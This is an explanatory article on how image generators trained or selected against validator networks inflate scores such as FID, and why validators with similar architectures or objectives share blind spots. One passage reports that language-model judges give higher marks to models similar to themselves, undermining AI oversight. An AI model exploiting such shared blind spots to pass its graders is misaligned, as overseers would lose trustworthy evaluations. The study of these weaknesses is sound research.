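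The table compares the original generators with the versions trained on FD-loss and AdvFD. The averages for the training networks are calculated from the published averages over six and over three networks. The original JiT models need many steps per image, while all the other versions need one.

| Generator | Further training | FID | Average FDr, training networks | Average FDr, held-out networks |
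|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | – | 1.68 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| JiT-B | None | 3.71 | 16.2 | 15.06 |
| JiT-B | FD-loss | 1.00 | 2.6 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B | AdvFD | 0.79 | 1.8 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | None | 2.59 | 11.2 | 10.27 |
| JiT-L | FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.0 | 5.46 |
| JiT-L | AdvFD | 0.73 | 0.8 | 3.20 |
| pMF-L | None | 2.72 | 10.6 | 7.62 |
| pMF-L | FD-loss | 0.78 | 1.5 | 2.72 |
| pMF-L | AdvFD | 0.77 | 1.2 | 2.57 |

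AdvFD improved on FD-loss under the held-out networks in each case, by 41% for JiT-L but only 6% for pMF-L. Training the additional Inception copy seems to matter. When Gao and colleagues froze it, JiT-B's held-out average was 8.71, slightly worse than with FD-loss alone. Adding a conventional GAN discriminator that scores small patches of the image also didn't help, giving a held-out average of 8.90.

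The gap between training and held-out networks remains, though. Before further training, JiT-L scored similarly on both groups. After AdvFD, its images are closer to the reference than real photographs are when measured with the training networks, but more than three times as far away as real photographs when measured with the held-out ones. For JiT-B, AdvFD lowered both groups' averages by about 30%, so their ratio barely changed.

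Gao and colleagues tested only ImageNet classes at 256×256 pixels, and they used example images rather than human ratings to show that the images look better. The trainable network cannot serve as an independent validator, because the generator has trained against it.

### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

A classifier's gradient can also affect the output of a finished generator. In diffusion models, classifier guidance adds a small push at each generation step towards images that a classifier assigns to the requested class. The samples then come approximately from the distribution

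$$\tilde p(z|c) \propto p(z|c)\,p(c|z)^w$$

where z is the partly noisy image, c is the class, and p(c|z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. With the strength w at zero, the classifier has no influence. As w grows, images that it labels confidently become more common, which tends to raise the Inception Score.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, asked whether guidance raises classifier-based scores simply because it acts as an adversarial attack on classifiers. To find out, they developed a form of guidance that uses no classifier. They trained one diffusion model to work both with and without a class label, and at each step exaggerated the difference between its two predictions:

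$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here ε(z,c) and ε(z) are the model's estimates of the noise in the image, made with and without the label. On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, guidance of strength 0.3 improved FID from 7.27 to 2.43 and raised IS from 82 to 158. At strength 4, IS reached 421, but FID worsened to 21.53 and the samples became less varied. Classifier guidance produces the same kind of trade-off.

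These gains therefore do not require an attack on a classifier. The experiment does not rule out that classifier guidance also has some adversarial effect. But the classifier that guides a diffusion model has to be trained on noisy images and is usually not the Inception network that computes the scores, so its errors would have to carry over to that network. *Generative Models* (2026) gives a simpler reason why classifier guidance tends to produce worse images than classifier-free guidance: a classifier can predict the label correctly while ignoring most of the image.

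The IS of 421 is also well above the 332 for real ImageNet images, although the two scores were measured at different resolutions. A team should therefore check variety even when it used no classifier to generate the images. For classifier-guided images, it should also compare guided and unguided samples using a validator unrelated to the guiding classifier.

### Pretrained features inside the discriminator

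Some GANs use a network already trained on ImageNet as part of the discriminator, which speeds up training and often improves FID. Even if this network is not Inception, the network used to compute FID, both have learned to separate the same 1,000 classes. The discriminator's gradients therefore push the generator towards features useful for ImageNet classification, which also improve FID.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues investigated what those features are in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022). FID uses activations that are a single linear step away from Inception's class scores. To find which parts of an image matter, they added one image at a time to a set of 49,999 generated images and calculated how strongly FID depended on each region of the added image. With photographs of faces, the most important regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet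 has no class for people or faces, so Inception had labelled the images as things like "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard", and FID depended most on the areas where those objects would be.

They then compared Projected FastGAN, which has an ImageNet-trained network in its discriminator, with StyleGAN2, which does not. The two had similar FIDs on faces and similar variety, but the Projected FastGAN images had clearly more distortions. People in an earlier study had also preferred StyleGAN2. The Fréchet distance with CLIP features was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2, consistent with that preference.

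Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that the pretrained network accidentally led the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details of the photographs. The comparison does not isolate this cause, since the two GANs also differ in other ways. But it shows that two generators can have equal FID when one is visibly worse, and that a feature network trained for another task can reveal the difference. Before training the GAN, a team can look for this problem by checking whether the discriminator and the validator were trained on the same labelled dataset.

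### Filtering the samples

A team can also use a validator to decide which images to keep, which changes the final dataset without changing the generator. The validator then provides only a decision or a weight for each image, which is much less information than a gradient, but the effect on the score can still be large. If the skin-lesion team deletes every image that its classifier labels differently from the requested class, the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images is 100% by construction.

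Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured the effect on FID by filtering StyleGAN2 images without changing any pixels. Their simple filter selected images so that each label was Inception's top prediction as often as it was for real images. A stronger filter started with about five times as many candidates as needed, gave each image a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize FID. The weights then determined each image's chance of entering the final set.

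The table gives the reduction in Fréchet distance across five datasets (faces, cats, cars, places and dogs). Both filters used only Inception, and the other networks served as checks.

| Feature network | How it was trained | Simple filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | ImageNet class labels | 8–11% | 42–72% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet class labels | 3–11% | 17–42% |
| SwAV | Without class labels | 0.4–3% | 6–17% |
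| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 0.3–2% | 4–11% |

On faces, the strong filter reduced FID from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a major advance in image generation, but the selected images showed no obvious improvement. Images with the highest and lowest weights contained realistic faces and visible flaws in roughly equal proportions, so the filter had not simply removed bad images. The Kernel Inception Distance, which applies a different formula to Inception features, had the same problem and fell by 87% or more on every dataset.

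The small reductions under CLIP do not rule out a slight real improvement. Filtering can produce one, as it did in Salimans and colleagues' test with human annotators. To distinguish a real improvement from a spurious one, a team should score the filtered and unfiltered sets with a network that played no part in the filtering. ResNet-50 would have been a poor choice because its scores also showed much of the spurious gain.

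### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Barratt and Sharma argue that routinely using validator scores to choose checkpoints, settings and architectures also pushes models indirectly towards adversarial examples. They don't measure how strong this effect is. Their score of 900 comes from following the gradient directly, so it is weak evidence of what this much weaker form of selection does.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID highly dependable for monitoring a training run, and report that when adjusting settings improves FID, the images generally look better too. They base this partly on personal communication with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models, which is extensive experience but not a controlled test. They trust FID less when two generators differ substantially in architecture or training, because one may reproduce ImageNet-related details better for reasons unrelated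 to quality.

This suggests that choosing between versions of one generator is safer than choosing between different kinds of generator. The winner's score still overstates its quality somewhat, because part of its lead is luck. A team can check its choice by generating new samples from the best few candidates and scoring them with a different validator. If the ranking changes, the original score was not a good basis for choosing between them.

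### When a whole field reports one score

A researcher who never optimizes FID can still be influenced by it through other people's work. Methods that improve the standard score are more likely to be published, and other researchers then build on them. Barratt and Sharma call this implicit optimization and expect it to matter only if a field pursues the same score for a long time.

Small differences in a standard score may also mean little. Barratt and Sharma computed the Inception Score of the same real CIFAR-10 images with two versions of Inception-v3 that were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, and got 9.74 and 10.85. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that one StyleGAN2 generator had an FID of 5.30 with the standard TensorFlow version of Inception and 3.69 with a PyTorch version. If researchers compare their own score with a competitor's score copied from an earlier paper, a difference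 caused by the version of Inception can look like progress.

There is some evidence that FID no longer tracks overall quality on ImageNet. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports that recent generators beat real validation images on FID but score much worse than them on average across six feature networks. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, real validation images have an FID of 1.68. The diffusion model REPA-E has a better FID, 1.17, but its average FDr over the six networks is 3.04, compared with 1.0 for real images. Drift-L, a one-step generator, has an FID of 1.43 and an average FDr of 10.51.

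Years of selecting models by FID could explain this pattern, but so could pretrained features or tuning in the individual models. Whatever the cause, FID alone would rank both generators above real photographs.

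## Why validators with similar architectures miss the same errors

Suppose the skin-lesion team distrusts its classifier and trains a second one to check the synthetic images. The second classifier assigns the requested label to 97% of them, close to the first classifier's 98%. Two classifiers that miss the same errors will accept the same bad images, so this agreement is useful evidence only if the second would have caught errors that the first misses.

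### What "matching" can mean

People describe several different situations as "matching", and these affect a validator's errors differently.

| What is shared | Example | Expected effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The team validates with the same network that it used to train or filter the generator | All errors are the same |
| Architecture, with a new random seed | The team retrains the same network design on the same photographs | Chance errors differ, but errors due to the design and the data remain |
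| Training data and labels | A convolutional network and a transformer both learn from the team's photographs | Both can pick up the same misleading cues |
| Training objective | Two different designs both learn to predict class labels | Both can ignore whatever the labels don't require |
| Layer types, between generator and validator | A convolutional validator scores images from a convolutional generator | The validator may miss traces that the generator's layers leave |

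Validators with similar architectures usually have other sources of error in common. Two copies of a classifier trained with different random seeds, for example, also share a training set and an objective. Changing only the architecture may not be enough to stop validators from missing the same errors. ResNet-50 has a different design from Inception, but it also showed much of the spurious gain from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' Inception-based filter, because it had learned the same ImageNet classes.

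### A simple model of correlated errors

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how misleading a second validator can be. Each candidate generator has a true quality Q, which two validators measure with errors E₁ and E₂:

$$S_1 = Q + E_1,\qquad S_2 = Q + E_2$$

Quality Q and the errors E₁ and E₂ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so each of them, and any weighted sum of them, follows a bell curve. Q has variance σ_Q² and is independent of the errors. Both errors have variance σ_E², and their correlation is r.

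The team keeps a generator because the first validator gave it a high score, s. Under these assumptions, the expected value of any of the variables is s times its covariance with S₁, divided by the variance of S₁. The covariance is σ_Q² for Q and σ_Q² + rσ_E² for S₂, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S_1=s]=s\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S_2\mid S_1=s]=s\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2+r\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

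If both variances are 1 and s is 3, a score that about one candidate in sixty would reach, the expected true quality is 1.5, so half of the score is error. A second validator with r = 0.8 repeats 80% of that error on average and gives an average score of 2.7, which looks like confirmation. One with r = 0.2 gives an average of 1.8, much closer to the expected true quality. Averaging ten validators that each have an error correlation of 0.8 with the original doesn't help, because the expected value of their average is still 2.7.

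A small drop in score between two validators is also ambiguous. The fall from 3 to 2.7 fits the case above, where the true quality is 1.5. It fits equally well if the validators are dissimilar (r = 0.2) and both very accurate (error variance 1/7), in which case the expected quality is about 2.6. To distinguish these cases, the team also needs to know how similar the validators' errors are.

### Why gradient training can be worse than selection

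The model covers only choosing among existing generators. Gradient training instead creates new images by moving in whatever direction raises the score fastest, and most of that increase may come from error in the score.

In a simple example, small changes to an image improve its true quality along a direction q, and the validator also rewards a useless direction e₁ at right angles to q. The gradient of the validator's score is q + e₁. If q has length 1 and e₁ has length 3, a small step along the gradient raises the score by 1² + 3² = 10 units for every unit of true quality, so 10% of the gain is real, compared with 50% in the selection example. If a second validator has an error direction e₂ of the same length, also at right angles to q, the same step raises its score by 1 + 9c units, where c is the cosine of the angle between e₁ and e₂. That is 8.2 units for c = 0.8 and 2.8 for c = 0.2.

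The length of e₁ depends on how sensitive the validator is to a pattern, regardless of how often the pattern occurs. A faint texture that hardly varies among ordinary images causes almost no error on them, but a generator can learn to add it to every image it produces. Two validators might therefore make similar errors on ordinary images and quite different ones on optimized images, or the reverse.

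### Adversarial examples that fool several networks

An adversarial example, an input optimized to make one network err, often fools other networks too. Researchers call this transfer, and it gives some idea of how many such errors networks share. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Szegedy and colleagues first examined transfer in 2014, and it can happen even between networks with different architectures and training data. Transfer should be rare if each network's errors were accidents of its own training.

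Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn from similar data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an adversary makes a small change to the image. The shape of a cat's ears is probably robust, while a faint pixel pattern that is more common in photographs of cats may be useful but fragile. Ordinary training aims only at accuracy, so a network learns both kinds of feature. Two networks trained on similar photographs are therefore likely to learn the same fragile patterns.

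"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether classifiers can learn from fragile patterns that people don't notice. Each CIFAR-10 training image was altered very slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled with that class. A fixed rule determined the new class, so all the dogs might become "cats". To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on these images labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. The fragile patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes.

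Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a dataset they had altered this way using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. So the fragile patterns come from the data, but the architecture affects how readily a network learns them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

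If a validator has learned patterns from one clinic's photographs, a generator that follows the validator's gradient could learn to add those patterns to its images. A second validator that had learned the same patterns would reward them too. Training the second validator on new photographs from the same clinic would not help, because those photographs would contain the same patterns.

### How much architecture matters

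If architecture affects which patterns a network learns, adversarial examples made to fool one network should fool networks with similar designs more often than those with different designs. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) compared vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks pretrained on a very large image collection. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, altered them to fool one network, and counted how many also fooled the other. They tried three attacks and reported results for the most successful one.

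The table shows the results for one transformer (ViT-L-16) and one BiT model (BiT-M-R50x1).

| Dataset | Examples made for BiT that fool the transformer | Examples made for the transformer that fool BiT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.5% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet | 11.8% | 34.3% |

Transfer was generally higher within each family, and high between independently trained copies of the same network. On ImageNet, however, transfer between two BiT models was only 28% in one direction and 24.9% in the other, lower than from the transformer to BiT. BiT examples also seldom fooled ordinary ResNets, although both are convolutional, so pretraining probably matters as well as architecture.

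If the asymmetry in the table also holds for generators, a transformer would be a better check on a generator fitted to a convolutional network than a convolutional network would be on a generator fitted to a transformer. But the asymmetry was measured on only one pair of networks, and the attacks made tiny changes to real photographs, whereas a generator produces whole images.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also reports that models with similar structures share more adversarial examples. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), adversarial examples made for convolutional networks transferred least to transformers. Among transformers, patch size affected transfer more than model size did, and transfer was extremely high between models with the same patch size. Replacing a small transformer with a larger one that uses the same patch size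 would therefore be a weak check.

The largest comparison, *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022), covers 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy and excludes those with unusual training, such as extra data. It measures how often examples made to fool one network also fool each of the others, and tests which of 13 design choices best explains the differences. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as other standard components, such as the activation function.

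When Hwang and colleagues grouped the networks by transfer, some groups included more than one basic type. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was grouped with Swin-T, a transformer. Both start by dividing the image into patches of 4×4 pixels. A transformer with 32-pixel patches was in a different group from those with 16-pixel patches. A team that wants a dissimilar validator should therefore consider how a network first processes the image, as well as whether it is a transformer.

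### How much the training objective matters

Hwang and colleagues compared networks with similar training. Li, Wang and colleagues varied the training objective instead in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They trained one ResNet-50 to predict labels and another by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to produce similar features for differently altered copies of the same image. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between the two networks even though they had the same architecture, but transferred well among ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 when all three had learned to predict labels.

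Li and colleagues conclude that the objective has much more influence than the architecture. Their evidence for the objective's influence is good, but the comparison may understate the effect of switching to a transformer because DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" disputes that fragile patterns, which small changes to an image can disrupt, are real features of the data. Its experiments trained networks with four objectives on versions of the CIFAR-10 images that kept only the features an ordinary label-trained classifier uses. Under contrastive learning, which doesn't use labels, the features learned from these images gave only 43% of the accuracy obtained with the original images, compared with 79% for images built from the features of a classifier hardened against adversarial attack. This suggests that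 the fragile patterns are mainly shortcuts for predicting labels. Two label-trained validators could still both rely on them, but a network trained without labels is less likely to.

The two kinds of network can still perform similarly on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues note that features learned without labels usually work well for classifying real images, even though adversarial examples transfer poorly. Two validators that agree on real test images may therefore disagree about images from a generator that has exploited one of them.

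### Patterns that disappear when an image shrinks

A convolutional generator and a convolutional validator can also share a blind spot because of how they resize images. The generator enlarges a small grid of numbers in stages, while the validator shrinks the image in stages. Enlarging can leave a fine repeating pattern that shrinking then erases.

A common way to double the length of a row of numbers is to insert a zero after each number and slide a small filter along the result. If the numbers are all 1 and the filter's weights are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the output is 0.9 where the filter is centred on an original number, because both neighbours are zero, and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 where it is centred on an inserted zero. A uniform area turns into a ripple of 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1. The generator could remove the ripple by learning outer weights that add up to the middle one, but it will learn this only if something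 in training penalizes the ripple.

If a generated image contains a ripple in which pixels alternate equally above and below 0.95, a validator that begins by averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels gets 0.95 everywhere, as it would for a smooth area. Its later layers cannot recover the difference. Its score stays the same if the ripple gets weaker or stronger around that average, so its gradient does not push the generator to remove the ripple. Any other validator that starts with the same averaging misses the ripple too, whatever its random seed, training data or objective.

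A convolutional network can learn to detect the ripple, because a first filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels would respond to it. The arithmetic therefore shows that the blind spot is possible, but not how common it is in trained networks. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work that describes convolution as a high-pass filter, which emphasizes fine detail, and self-attention as a low-pass filter, which smooths it. A transformer might therefore be worse at detecting a ripple than the convolutional network it replaces, even if its errors differ in most other respects.

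Preprocessing can also make validators miss the same errors. If the skin-lesion team shrinks 512-pixel images to 224 pixels before classification, a fine ripple may be lost to every validator, whatever its architecture. The team can look for such patterns without a classifier by comparing the frequency spectra of real and generated images at full size.

### Do critics favour GANs that resemble them?

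Two studies tested related questions on GANs themselves, and their results seem to point in opposite directions.

In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) scored each generator by training a new critic to separate its images from real test images. A higher score means the images were easier to separate, so lower is better. The critic closely resembled DCGAN's discriminator and used the WGAN-GP objective. On CIFAR-10, a DCGAN trained with that objective scored 12.97, compared with 16.17 for PixelCNN++ and 18.11 for a variational autoencoder (a model that learns to compress and reconstruct images). The best-scoring model therefore matched the critic in both architecture and objective, and Gulrajani and colleagues suggest that the similar objective may explain its lead.

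The GAN may also have been better. WGAN-GP beat PixelCNN++ on GAN-test and GAN-train too, and neither measure uses a GAN objective. To measure the bias, Gulrajani and colleagues would have needed to score the same three models with a critic of a different design and objective.

The GAN even beat the real training images, which scored 14.62. The critic is supposed to penalize memorization, so this result is not a sign of bias towards GANs. How well it penalizes memorization depends on its size. In a test on small ImageNet images, a critic with a quarter as many channels per layer rated about 33,000 memorized photographs better than a GAN's output. The full-sized critic still rated the GAN's output better than a million memorized photographs. Critics with the same types of layer can therefore differ in how well they detect missing variety.

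Gulrajani and colleagues also describe earlier work that gives clearer evidence about the effect of the training objective. Researchers trained two Real NVP models on CelebA faces, one to maximize the likelihood of the real images and the other against a critic. Each model beat the other on the measure it was trained on.

Im, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training*, found that GANs did not score better when evaluated with the same criterion used to train them. They trained DCGAN with the original GAN objective, W-DCGAN with the Wasserstein distance, and LS-DCGAN with a least-squares loss. They then trained new critics with these criteria to score each GAN, but used the original criterion only on handwritten digits because it was unstable.

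| Dataset | Critic's criterion | DCGAN | W-DCGAN | LS-DCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wasserstein | 8.84 | 9.88 | 7.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Least squares | −0.0408 | −0.0421 | −0.0535 |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | Wasserstein | 3.79 | 2.92 | 3.37 |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | Least squares | −0.146 | −0.206 | −0.173 |

The Wasserstein and least-squares critics both ranked LS-DCGAN first on CIFAR-10 and W-DCGAN first on bedrooms. W-DCGAN came last on CIFAR-10 even under its own Wasserstein criterion, although the differences between GANs under that criterion were not statistically significant. The results were similar across four critic widths, the widest with five times as many channels as the narrowest. Volunteers also compared pairs of image sets from CIFAR-10 generators. The Wasserstein critic matched their choice in 128 of 131 cases and the least-squares critic in 122.

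This is fairly strong evidence that a critic can rank GANs sensibly even when it shares one GAN's objective. It is weaker evidence about architecture, because all the critics were convolutional and all the generators were GANs. If every GAN left the same ripple in its images and no critic could detect it, all the scores would be too favourable by a similar amount and the ranking would not change. A critic may therefore rank GANs sensibly against each other but still score them too favourably against other kinds of model. This makes the results compatible with those of Gulrajani and colleagues, who compared a GAN with such models.

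The criteria did not always give the same ranking, either. In a comparison of six GANs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, DCGAN came third under both critics but fifth under FID. In another experiment with these six types of GAN, which Im and colleagues report in an appendix, EBGAN came second under the Wasserstein critic but fifth under the least-squares critic.

Some disagreements between validators are noise. On the bedroom images, Wasserstein critics trained with 300 real examples agreed with those trained with 90,000 only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while least-squares critics agreed 88% of the time. Before attributing a changed ranking to a validator's architecture, a team should retrain the original validator with a new random seed and a new sample of data to see whether the ranking changes anyway.

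### Measuring how similar two validators are

A team can estimate how similar its validators' errors are by running both on labelled real images. Raw agreement is misleading, because accurate classifiers agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

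$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

c_obs is the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 94% of images, k is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, so their errors overlap a great deal.

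A high k is a good reason to look for a different second validator. A low k is less conclusive because it is measured on ordinary images, and the two networks might still give high scores to the same artificial pattern. The team can test for this by making adversarial examples for one validator and counting how many fool the other, as Hwang and colleagues did.

Similar errors also affect language models that grade other language models. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. They measured similarity with an extended version of error consistency that also registers whether two models choose the same wrong answer. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but the correlation was still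 between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for it. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this.

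## Experiments that train GANs to fool a separate classifier

Adversarial examples suggest that networks with similar designs share blind spots, but these examples are altered photographs rather than generated images. A more direct test is to train a generator against one classifier and then score its images with other classifiers. Pathak and Dufour ran such a test at Google Research in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023). Unlike the skin-lesion team's classifier, theirs separate real images from generated ones.

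### How the experiment works

The experiment runs in rounds. In round 0, Pathak and Dufour trained a group of ordinary GANs from different random starting weights. They then froze the generators and trained new classifiers to separate the generators' images from real ones. In round 1, they trained new GANs from scratch with one of the frozen classifiers in the generator's loss, and afterwards trained new classifiers on the new generators' images. Later rounds repeated this with one frozen classifier from each earlier round. In round i, training minimizes

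$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\Big[\log D(G(z))+\phi\sum_{j<i}\log C_j(G(z))\Big]$$

Here D is the GAN's discriminator and C_j is the frozen classifier from round j, which also estimates the probability that an image is real. The weight φ sets how much each classifier counts relative to the discriminator.

Pathak and Dufour tested the new generators with held-out classifiers from the previous round. These had different starting weights and had trained on images from different generators, but they shared the task, the real dataset and, in the basic test, the architecture of the classifier in the loss.

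The test also depends on a preliminary finding that separately trained copies of a GAN leave many of the same artefacts, the properties that regularly distinguish a generator's images from real ones. A classifier trained on images from a single StyleGAN2 did not reliably detect images from other StyleGAN2s that differed only in their starting weights. When it was trained on images from several, it became extremely accurate on images from new ones. Pathak and Dufour used 15 generators to train each StyleGAN2 classifier, but only three for DCGAN, whose copies were more alike.

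### A small GAN on handwritten digits

The first setting was a small DCGAN trained on MNIST. When the classifier had enough weight in the loss, the DCGAN learned to fool it but not held-out classifiers. Raising the classifier's weight from a tenth of the discriminator's to an equal share also degraded the samples from varied digits to near-identical strokes.

A team in this position could notice the problem because the images would look bad and a second classifier of the same design would give different results from the first.

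### StyleGAN2 on faces

Neither warning sign appeared in the second setting, which used StyleGAN2s trained on the FFHQ face photographs. Held-out ResNet-50 classifiers detected 99.3% of the images from ordinary StyleGAN2s, but only 2.8% of the images from StyleGAN2s trained against a different ResNet-50. The average FID barely changed, from 36.98 to 36.62, and Pathak and Dufour saw no loss of quality when they inspected the images.

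These FIDs are far above the 5.30 that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured for StyleGAN2 faces, so only the comparison between rounds is informative. There was also no formal study with human raters.

It would be badly wrong here to read near-chance accuracy as teams normally do, as a sign that the generated and real images are nearly indistinguishable. In a related test, held-out ResNet-50s detected 5% of the generated images and recognized at least 98% of the real ones, for an overall accuracy of about 52%. But when Pathak and Dufour trained new ResNet-50s on images from the new generators, these classifiers detected 99.6% of the images from generators they had not trained on.

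The GAN, the dataset and the classifier all changed between the two settings, so the larger generator is only one possible cause of the difference in results.

### What changes with the classifier's architecture

Pathak and Dufour also used two other convolutional networks on the faces, Inception-v3 and the much smaller MobileNetV2. The table shows the average share of generated images that held-out classifiers detected.

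| Generator trained against | Detected by ResNet-50 | Detected by Inception-v3 | Detected by MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 51% | 31% |
| Inception-v3 | 74% | 16% | 36% |
| MobileNetV2 | 50% | 53% | 41% |

For ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, detection was lowest when the held-out classifier had the same architecture as the classifier used in the loss. Pathak and Dufour conclude that copies of either network learn much the same artefacts, while the two architectures learn largely different ones.

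The figures also show that a generator trained to fool one architecture can partly fool another. All three architectures were extremely accurate on images from ordinary StyleGAN2s, so 51% is a large drop for Inception-v3. But Inception-v3 would still have exposed the problem. If it recognized 98% of real images, its overall accuracy on the generators trained against ResNet-50 would be about 75%, well above chance.

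MobileNetV2 detected an average of 41% of the images from generators trained against its own architecture, but the rate varied greatly between copies. Pathak and Dufour trained ten MobileNetV2 classifiers and a generator against each one. Among six of the classifiers, a generator trained against any one also fooled the others, which detected at most 22% of its images. The same six detected at least 98% of the images from generators trained against two of the other classifiers, but those two detected only 17% to 59% of the images from generators trained against the six. Whether retraining a small validator with a new random seed reveals a problem can therefore depend on the seed.

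Pathak and Dufour suggest that network size explains the difference. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 have more than 20 million parameters each and may learn most of the artefacts that their designs can detect, so copies of the same network learn many of the same artefacts. MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million parameters and may learn only some of the artefacts it could detect. Generators trained against several MobileNetV2s at once fooled held-out copies more reliably, which supports this explanation. But the three networks differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

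The results also seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples transfer well between ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 when both were trained to predict class labels. Here the networks were trained to recognize generated images, and fooling one only partly fooled the other. Validators that share errors on one task may share fewer on another, so a team should measure shared errors on the task it cares about.

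Three convolutional networks are a small sample, and it includes no transformers. Pathak and Dufour used only one GAN architecture and one dataset in each setting, and both GANs are now old. They expect the findings to apply to GANs generally but leave testing this to future work. It is also unclear whether the findings carry over to data such as patient records or network traffic.

### New artefacts replace old ones

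Pathak and Dufour continued the StyleGAN2 experiment for five rounds, using only ResNet-50 classifiers. Each entry below is the share of generated images that a round's classifiers detected when tested on generators they had not trained on.

| Classifiers trained in | Round 0 images | Round 1 images | Round 2 images | Round 3 images | Round 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
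| Round 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Round 2 | 0.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Round 3 | 0.4% | 86.8% | 18.4% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Round 4 | 0.7% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 6.8% | 85.8% |
| Average FID of the images | 36.98 | 36.62 | 36.67 | 36.39 | 36.83 |

In every round, the generators fooled the classifiers from all earlier rounds, but new classifiers detected most of their images. The generators in each round had trained separately, so they must have developed many of the same new artefacts. Detection fell from 99.6% to 85.8%, which may mean that the generators were starting to differ from one another.

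The round 0 column shows that the round 1 classifiers detected almost no ordinary StyleGAN2 images, which means these artefacts were new. If ordinary StyleGAN2s had produced them all along and the first classifiers had merely overlooked them, the round 1 classifiers should have detected those images too.

Training against the classifier removed the artefacts it relied on, but the real and generated distributions stayed almost as far apart as they can be in total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A round 1 classifier labels as generated about 99.6% of the output of round 1 generators and at most 5% of real images, so the distance is at least 0.996 − 0.05, or about 0.95. The same calculation for ordinary StyleGAN2s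 gives about 0.94. The measure doesn't reflect how visible a difference is, so the images may still look realistic.

A generator can learn to fool a classifier without getting closer to the real data. Suppose real images score about 0 on some measure of texture and an ordinary generator's images score about 1. A classifier that labels everything above 0.5 as generated is almost perfect. Training the generator to fool this classifier lowers its images' texture scores, but the classifier doesn't penalize scores below 0, so the images may end up at −1. They would then pass as real, although they are as far from real images as before. A new classifier could detect them by labelling everything below −0.5 as generated, but it would accept the original generator's images.

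Pathak and Dufour did not test for this mechanism, but another of their results fits it. In a variant of the experiment, each generator trained only against a classifier from the previous round. The generators then alternated between two sets of artefacts, and classifiers from two rounds earlier could easily detect them.

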